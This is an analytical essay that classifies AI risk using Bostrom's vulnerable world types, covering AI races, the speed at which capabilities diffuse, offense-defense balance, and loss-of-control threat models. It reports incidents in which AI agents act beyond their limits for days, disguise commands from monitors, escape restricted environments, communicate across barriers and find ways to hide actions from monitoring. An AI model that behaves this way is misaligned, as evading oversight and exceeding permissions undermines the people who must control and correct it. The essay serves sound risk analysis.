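For a person, L includes prison or death. For an agent that places no value on its own survival, deletion matters only if it sets back the agent's aim, which it may not do if another copy continues the work. If L is zero, even a 99 per cent chance of capture is no deterrent. The agents that gave up their own runs at Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this. A threat to fine or imprison an agent's owner could still work, but only by deterring the owner.

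Changing motives looks more promising for software than for people. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future technology, and if one is enough, half the residual is still far too many. But a developer that found a dangerous tendency in an AI model could retrain the model and replace every copy the developer runs. That would help a great deal if the retraining worked, though it would not change copies that other people had already downloaded.

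Preventive policing could also be easier with AI agents than with people. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He suggests this might one day cost about $140 per person a year. Most people would hate to live like that. But a company can record everything its agents do with far fewer objections, though its customers may care about their own privacy. It can also switch all the agents off at once. AISI stopped every run within an hour of raising the alarm.

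By then, however, its agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days. Records can also be wrong, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Cotra and her fellow investigators examined contained a command that an agent had disguised as a different one. And a company can monitor only the computers it controls. If an agent managed to copy itself elsewhere, the police might have to find copies in many countries, and the agent could keep running if even one country refused to cooperate. Bostrom worries about this weakness in global governance.

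### A danger that waits for a trigger

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a danger that builds up before any AI system does anything wrong. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's aims.

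They distinguish what a system can do from what its surroundings let it do. An "affordance" is an opportunity to affect the world, such as an internet connection, and a "permission" is the authority to use it. They expect economic and strategic pressures to push AI into more important work with wider access, so they think society will probably reach the state of vulnerability unless it manages these pressures carefully. They think a society in that state is highly likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually.

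Solving alignment would not be enough, because pure malfunctions could still trigger a loss of control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year misalignment has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a loss of control and a pure malfunction has a 0.5 per cent chance. A trigger becomes more likely than not within 28 years. If researchers eliminated misalignment, this would take 139 years. Stix and colleagues therefore want society to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", with tests, monitoring, limits on access and emergency plans that keep a trigger from ever leading to disaster.

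In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability usually arises from a discovery. AI agents could make civilization vulnerable without one, as companies and governments gave existing systems more access. Removing that access could end the vulnerability, whereas nobody can undo the discovery of "easy nukes". But removing it might be very hard once hospitals or armies depended on the systems.

The sequence in Stix and colleagues' argument also spans several types, and none of the four describes all of it. Competition between a few powerful developers or states could lead them to grant too much access, which would be Type-2a. Millions of small permissions could add up to the same result, as in Type-2b. A pure malfunction after that would be closest to Type-0.

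Their forecast is less certain than their definition. They do not estimate the probability of any particular disaster. Their scale runs from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. The July incidents would probably count as deviations. Even if society is almost certain to face some loss-of-control threat, that threat may not kill 15 per cent of humanity.

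### The reply that people are still the actors

A defender of Bostrom's types can reply that an AI system can be dangerous without being an actor. The systems in Carlsmith's argument plan for themselves, but people can supply the planning and the understanding of power, while the AI supplies the capability. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. The people behind it chose the target and planned the attack.

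Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that is superb at breaking into computers and manipulating people but never sets its own goals. The agency's staff decide what to attack, when to hide and what to do if someone notices. Together, the staff and the software have everything Carlsmith's argument requires. The case is Type-2a if the agency acts out of fear of a rival, and Type-1 if a doomsday cult uses the same system instead. Such combinations could also become dangerous sooner than fully independent AI, because the software needs fewer capabilities.

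This reply shows that much AI risk fits the existing types, but it is weaker where people do little of the planning. TechCentral.ie quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody could easily have directed the agents, because they posted the 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all.

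The defender can point out that people built the agents, set the tasks and decided how much access to allow. On this view, the July incidents were failures by OpenAI and AISI, much as an explosion is a failure by the owners of a chemical plant. That seems right for systems that people can switch off, since someone is responsible for letting them run. The view would be much less helpful if people lost that ability, because the original decision would explain how the disaster began but not why it continued against everyone's wishes.

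### Defining a fifth type

A fifth type could cover this case. Worded like Bostrom's own definitions, a "Type-3 vulnerability" might be:

> There is some level of technology at which AI agents are able to devastate civilization and, in a world with limited preventive policing and limited global governance, are extremely likely to do so through actions that no person intended and that people cannot stop in time.

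The definition covers only the policing and governance parts of the default condition because the agents' motives need not be human. The words "no person intended" exclude a cult or government that orders its agents to attack. The word "actions" excludes strangelets, which would destroy the planet without making any choice.

One objection to adding a fifth type is that every such disaster would start with a human decision. Somebody would have built the agents by mistake (Type-0) or under competitive pressure (Type-2a), or many people would have given them too much access (Type-2b). But "easy nukes" also starts with a human decision, to do research in nuclear physics, and Bostrom classifies it by the people who later set off the bombs. If he classified AI the same way, by who does the damage, he would need a category for the agents.

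The new type would overlap with the existing four, but those already overlap with one another. A race between developers could be a Type-2a vulnerability and also produce agents that create a Type-3 vulnerability. The first label would refer to why people built the agents, and the second to what happened once they had.

The July incidents fit only one part of the definition, since no person intended the agents' actions. The agents did not come close to devastating civilization, and people were able to stop them.

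## The view that AI is not a black ball

People stopped the agents in both July incidents, and some writers expect such ordinary measures to be enough for most problems with AI. These writers can argue that AI is not a black ball without showing that it is safe, since a technology with a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilization would still be gray.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The risks they take most seriously include inequality, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in some occupations. They don't use Bostrom's colours, but in his terms the AI they describe would be a gray ball rather than a white one.

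### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building products that use them, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two stages take time. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the benefits did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

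Slow adoption gives people time to find faults while the stakes are low. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips quickly and takes the order so literally that it steals them. Its owners would shut it down long before anybody let a similar system run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI system without being sure of its aims. People can audit and monitor it, install automatic cut-offs, and give it access only to what its task requires. They do not have to trust its judgement completely or approve its every action, which would waste most of its speed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to gain power, so they think the outcome depends entirely on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep growing, but they want to stop AI from using them to gain power.

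They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers had good reason to keep measuring, and a speculative risk can turn out to be real. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. It also disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

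The July incidents support the critics on one point. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption offered no protection. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also accepts that the framework might fail after a sudden break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

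Narayanan and Kapoor would use regulation to stop AI races. Companies neglect safety when the harm falls on other people, as American steamboat and meatpacking companies once did, and the race ends when the law makes companies bear the consequences. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, and nuclear power didn't start an arms race as nuclear weapons did.

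That argument is convincing for a faulty medical device but much less so for a superintelligence, whose failure would not stay within one country. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't address the danger that AI could make a first strike attractive.

### Which risks slow adoption reduces

Adoption has been slow. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half.

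AI capabilities have advanced faster. Kapoor and Narayanan's second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability in 2026 and that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI.

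The table applies this distinction to the risks in the earlier sections.

| Risk | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|
| People lose influence as firms and governments automate | Slows the process directly |
| A criminal or terrorist misuses AI | Hardly hinders the attacker, and may leave defenders unprepared |
| An AI system escapes control | Limits its access to the outside world, but offers little protection during development |
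| Developers race to build superintelligence | Reduces revenue, but the hope of winning may be enough to sustain the race |
| A state uses AI to strike first | Makes little difference if that state's armed forces adopt it |

Slow adoption is therefore good evidence against a rapid Type-2b disaster, but weak evidence against most of the others. It can even make misuse more dangerous, because a hospital has to buy, test and install its defences, while a criminal needs only a working tool.

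### Whether defence keeps up

For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding these flaws for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did.

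The precedent is encouraging, but the early history of the internet is less so. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to AI.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a reason to expect such a pattern. Suppose a piece of software has N hidden flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, with neither number above N, and each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Defenders fix everything they find, so the expected number of flaws that attackers can exploit is

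A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers can exploit the ones they find that defenders miss. If each side finds 10 flaws, attackers can exploit 9. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25, because defenders have missed half of the flaws that attackers found. It falls back to 9 if each side finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

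Better AI could shift the balance towards defence sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. But the simple formula doesn't account for the new flaws programmers create, which defenders also have to outpace.

A larger problem is that many defenders may not keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations slow to adopt new defences, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest. In the example above, if attackers go from finding 10 flaws to finding 90 while a hospital's defenders still find 10, the number of flaws the attackers can exploit rises from 9 to 81.

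The practical evidence from 2025 and 2026 is promising but limited. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google's fuzzers for open-source software found potential security problems more effectively after Google added language models to them. They also describe defenders using AI to analyse threats and watch for exposed systems. These results show that AI can find weaknesses, but systems remain vulnerable until someone installs the fixes. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan described two efforts to strengthen defenders, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, as important but insufficient. They want similar help for schools, small businesses and government agencies.

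### Where defence may not catch up

The pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe does not apply to every kind of attack. It is certain to appear if four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it gets through anywhere.

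Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If there is one interceptor for every missile and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Multiplying both sides' weapons by 100 multiplies the damage by 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. There is some room for optimism, because an outbreak can be stopped without protecting everyone. If each patient would infect three others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are fully protected. But a new disease might spread before a vaccine can be developed and distributed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with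 a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether offence or defence is ahead probably isn't very useful, since the goal is to help defence either way. That is sensible advice for a policymaker, but it does not settle whether AI is a black ball. A small improvement in defence might prevent many attacks and still leave devastation extremely likely.

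### The Friendly World Hypothesis

AI could be a gray ball even if some other technology is a black one. A more broadly optimistic view is that the urn probably holds no black balls. Nielsen calls a rough converse of Bostrom's claim the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the extinction of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

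The two hypotheses are not exact opposites. Both could be false if there were a 40 per cent chance of reaching such capabilities. Both could also be true, because Nielsen's version concerns the end of civilization and Bostrom's threshold is much lower. A technology that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could never do worse would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's. Nielsen chose his version because he found it interesting in its own right, and he sees the positions between the two as a continuum.

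Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies people might ever develop. Somebody could in theory refute the Friendly World Hypothesis by inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out, but Nielsen notes that even this would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The danger of a technology such as fire also depends on the protections around it.

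People can still judge one hypothesis more plausible than the other. Nielsen tacitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, but he thinks the last century of science gives serious reason to doubt it. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff, who predicted as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his knowledge of ordinary explosives was a poor guide to a new kind.

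The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making situations like "easy nukes" more likely, and warns against relying too much on governance to prevent extreme scenarios. His scepticism is a good reply to claims that the danger is visibly growing. It has less force against Bostrom's hypothesis, because one unexpected discovery would be enough, even without a steady trend. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that broad, fast progress can lower the chance of drawing a black ball, and that a global surveillance state might increase the risk to humanity.

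### AI as protection

AI might also help protect the world from black balls. Bostrom recommends faster progress on technologies that monitor disease outbreaks or detect secret weapons programmes, and AI could contribute to both. For instance, if it could reliably pick out undeclared weapons factories in satellite images, states would have less need to trust one another's promises. AI can also help screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and design vaccines.

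Nielsen suggests aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He admits he does not yet know how to build it, and a dictator could use the same tools. Protective research has a similar drawback. Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding software flaws can also help attackers.

Even complete success would not show that AI is a gray ball. If states avoided a disastrous AI race only because AI let them verify a treaty, AI would still have created the vulnerability that it helped to stabilize.

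### What "by default" requires

Many years without a disaster would not settle the question either, because "by default" means without special precautions. If civilization survived only because governments' special precautions worked, AI would still have been a black ball. For nuclear weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan list international inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, all made easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to obtain. They think a similar regime for AI would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and would grow more demanding over time.

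However, Bostrom's default condition includes police, courts and safety regulators. Most of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, such as software patches, audits and rewards for reporting flaws, are possible under that condition. If those measures are enough, AI is a gray ball. Some of their other proposals, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are harder to place. Within one country, such screening is routine regulation, but if a single unscreened supplier anywhere could enable a catastrophe, screening would require a kind of global governance that does not yet exist.

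It also matters whether governments would take the ordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little to build resilience and has yet to act even on widely supported proposals, such as transparency and auditing. They warn that governments that fail to invest may later have to take extraordinary action. If such neglect is very likely and would usually be fatal, AI could be a black ball even though competent governments could have made it harmless with their existing powers.

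## What would decide between these views

Even if governments have the powers to keep AI safe, they may not use them, so the classification depends partly on how people behave. The most important questions are whether developers would wait if they could all agree to, how long a dangerous capability can remain limited to a few actors, and whether small failures come before a devastating one. Events in the second half of 2026 are relevant to all three questions but don't settle any of them.

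### Would developers wait if their rivals did?

We can distinguish the race (Type-2a) from the hidden flaw (Type-0) by asking whether an agreement that everyone trusted would prevent the disaster. It would prevent a disaster caused by a race but not one caused by a hidden flaw.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out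 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

People caught in a Type-2a race would probably write a letter like this. But the signers were self-selected, so it is hard to tell how many of their colleagues disagree.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is more specific about who has to cooperate. In it, he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals do. Limiting the speed of progress would require the other companies to cooperate, and a worldwide slowdown would require authoritarian governments to cooperate too. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for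 researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would be a much smaller concession than slowing research, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

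An executive risks little by saying that he would wait if everyone else did, especially if he doubts that they will. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later proposals for regulation an attempt to burden smaller competitors. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but an insincere executive might have said much the same. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would wait, and that it is 90 per cent likely to say it would if that is true and 60 per cent likely to say it would if that is false. Hearing the company say it would wait then raises the chance only to 60 per cent.

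Actual pauses are better evidence. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That month it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

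Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that dozens of engineers moved from improving model capabilities to safety, security and related work. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

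Neither company waited for a binding promise from its rivals before pausing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no laboratory would slow down alone, so the pauses count against the most pessimistic account of the race.

The pauses fit a milder version of the race account quite well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care when its lead is bigger, so a company that is three months ahead might spend six weeks on safety and still expect to win. OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain this way if Karpf is right that Anthropic was beating it. But they were short, and a company has selfish reasons to repair its security before continuing. A pause that lasted longer than the company's lead, or one by a company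 that was well behind, would be much stronger evidence against the race account.

Even sincere developers would wait only so long, so the type of vulnerability they face can depend on how long a dangerous flaw takes to find and fix. Suppose they would wait six weeks on their own and two years under an agreement they trusted. If the flaw takes a month, they avoid the disaster either way. If it takes a year, they avoid it only under the agreement, and the vulnerability is Type-2a. If it takes five years, then even under the agreement they would go ahead after two, honestly believing they had done enough, and the vulnerability is Type-0.

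Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, makes this last possibility look realistic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and replies that even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, an agreement to meet those standards could succeed completely without preventing disaster. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman were less confident than Amodei that good engineering would be enough. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), they warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

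Governments have been less willing to wait. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both reactions suggest a race between states. But Trump might also reject a slowdown because he thinks the danger is small, and then even a reliable Chinese promise to slow down would not change his mind. His refusal matters because governments can make companies wait. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials raised concerns about its capabilities.

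One way to find out would be to ask each company, in confidence, how long it would pause if all its competitors had to do the same. If the answers were in years while voluntary pauses still lasted weeks, competition would explain most of the difference. If the answers were also in weeks, the likely explanation would be that the companies think weeks are enough. The answers would have to bind the companies, or they would be little better as evidence than the September statements.

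Antitrust law may interfere with this experiment. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If companies fear such lawsuits, their failure to agree on a slowdown is weak evidence that they would refuse to wait.

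### How long can a dangerous capability stay in a few hands?

A capability can move from Type-2a to Type-1 as it spreads from a few powerful actors to the public, so its classification depends on who can use it.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, although the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, and Bostrom notes that without spies it would have taken only another year or two. More than 70 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew, no group outside a government had ever had one. The scarcity of nuclear material helped keep the number down.

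AI capabilities can spread quickly because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Once an equally capable model can be downloaded, people need suitable computers to run it, but they don't need rare materials or anyone's permission.

Some of this spread is hard to prevent. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers, which can copy some of the better model's abilities without stealing the model itself. The programmer Simon Willison records that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while denying that it ever wanted to ban open-weight models. Models can also be stolen outright, so Anthropic now trains sensitive ones on isolated computers. UA.News reports that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its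 own systems.

A capability can also be available to more actors than it seems. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. A company that keeps a model to itself still has to trust its employees and, after the July incidents, the model's own agents.

A high price can limit who uses a capability even after it is no longer secret. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan, experts noted that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. That barrier lasts only while computing stays expensive and nobody finds a more efficient method. If an attack cost $10 million today and the price fell tenfold each year, it would cost $10,000 in three years. A great many people could then afford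 it, instead of a few governments and large companies.

The ability to find unknown flaws in software shows how the type of vulnerability might change. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, and could let an attacker run their own code on affected systems. While only one developer has this ability, the main dangers are that the developer makes a mistake or that somebody steals the model.

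Once several companies and states have an AI model capable of cyberattacks, each may fear what the others will do. A state might attack a rival's computers before the rival attacks its own, which is the Type-2a incentive. When anyone can download a model with the same ability, deterring a few governments is no longer enough, and the danger is closer to Type-1. Cyberattacks may never do enough damage to count as a civilizational vulnerability, but an AI capability in biology could spread in the same way.

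Defenders benefit from the time before a capability spreads only if they act quickly enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers corrected a fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents found that attackers could exploit the fault. If open-weight models had matched those agents four months after the correction, attackers could have had about three months to exploit it. The developers would presumably have released the fix sooner if they had known about the danger, but the case shows that even a finished fix can take months to reach users.

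The lag also limits how long a few companies can usefully slow down. Suppose the followers are L months behind and continue at the leaders' old speed, while the leaders slow to a fraction v of that speed. The followers catch up after

L/(1 − v)

months. The table gives the results for three possible lags.

| Followers' lag | Leaders stop completely | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at three-quarters speed |
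|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

With a four-month lag, the leaders could not stop for the year or two that Amodei wants and keep their lead unless the followers slowed down too. The followers might have to slow down if they depend on copying the leaders, and Alberto thinks other companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But if many followers can advance on their own, an agreement among a few companies will not last, and a few powerful actors can no longer solve the problem.

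Better measurements could largely settle which view is right. For each dangerous capability, testers could record when a developer first finds it, when a downloadable model first passes the same test, and how much that model costs to run. A general benchmark might mislead, since a downloadable model could nearly match the leading models at mathematics and be far behind them at biology. Laboratory trials would still have to show whether ordinary people could use the capability. If the gap between the developer's discovery and the downloadable model stayed at several years, Type-2a would describe the danger better for most of that time. A gap of a few months would leave very little time before Type-1 became the main concern, unless defences usually arrived first.

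### Do failures give warning before they devastate?

If AI fails in small ways before it fails disastrously, people have a chance to find the flaw, and a Type-0 disaster becomes less likely. If developers see these warnings and go ahead anyway, pressure from rivals is more likely to be the reason, which would make the vulnerability Type-2a. If the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, even careful developers could be caught out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from faults while the stakes are low.

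The 2026 incidents look like early warnings. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Amodei says the attack helped convince him to call for a slowdown, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

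Even $500 billion in damage would be only a warning on Bostrom's scale, because it is about a thousandth of the economic loss that would count as devastation. But Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

How much warning to expect before a devastating failure depends on how widely failures vary in size. Suppose one in ten failures above any given size is at least ten times that size. Devastation would then have a 10 per cent chance of coming before any failure at least a tenth as bad, and a 0.1 per cent chance of coming before any failure at least a thousandth as bad. If the proportion were one in two, these chances would be 50 per cent and 12.5 per cent.

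These figures rest on the assumption that large failures have the same causes as small ones. Pessimists dispute this, because a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Small failures would then come mainly from systems too weak or too careless to hide their aims. As systems improved, small failures might become rarer while the danger grew, and people could easily mistake the decline for progress on safety.

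The evidence about concealment is mixed. In OpenAI's September exercise, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and found ways to communicate across barriers. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. Human reviewers might not find the next such weakness in time.

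A warning also has to make people act. Bostrom thinks that in "easy nukes", the destruction of a few great cities would create strong public support for harsh measures, even for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Where the evidence is less obvious, he warns, the will to take strong preventive action may never develop. An AI incident that hurts nobody is much less obvious evidence of danger than the destruction of a city. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans in 2026, but Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new laws in response.

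Governments may not do enough about a danger even when everyone accepts that it exists. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. President Kennedy later estimated that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Bostrom considers the reply that governments would have done more if the risk had been greater, but calls it "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization. He adds that protection might be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before, because people might deny the danger until it was too late.

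Warnings also differ between the types. A series of small bombings or cyberattacks could alert people to a Type-1 vulnerability, but a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen might leave them no chance to act on the warning. The gradual loss of human influence might produce many ambiguous warnings, such as a fall in entry-level hiring. A race may give the clearest warnings and continue anyway, because competitors who understand the danger still fear each other.

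How long each further incident goes unnoticed will help show which view is right, but the number of incidents alone will not. There is more reason to expect warnings if monitors keep catching harmful actions within minutes as models improve, and less if reviewers increasingly find them months later in old records. Amodei's forecast can also be checked by September 2027, although a quiet year would show only that he was wrong about the timing, or that developers had responded to the danger.

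Researchers could test concealment more directly by training a model to have a harmful aim and asking auditors who do not know the aim to find it. If the auditors kept succeeding with more capable models, the claim that a fatal flaw would stay invisible would become less plausible. The auditors might still miss an aim that arose on its own, because a model trained to hide an aim may hide it differently from a model that has its own reasons to.

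## What each classification implies for governance

Governments have to choose safeguards before anyone knows which type of vulnerability AI creates, if it creates one. A safeguard against one type may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Bostrom matches remedies to types but barely discusses AI, so most of the AI measures below are based on his reasoning but are not his own proposals.

### Bostrom's remedies

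More caution can help with a Type-0 vulnerability, where responsible people go ahead with a technology because they misjudge its danger. Bostrom considers caution a weak remedy in general, and it works here only if less careful actors don't go ahead with the same technology afterwards. For AI, caution mostly means testing a model before release and letting outsiders check the tests, which reduces the risk only if somebody acts on the results.

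For Type-1, Bostrom relies on preventive policing because the alternatives are unreliable. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker is sure to be caught. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and it can backfire, as it did when scientists argued in public over whether to publish certain bird flu results and drew more attention to them. Restricting materials works well for plutonium but not for glass, metal and batteries, which people already have. For AI misuse, milder forms of prevention include checking who uses the most capable models and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

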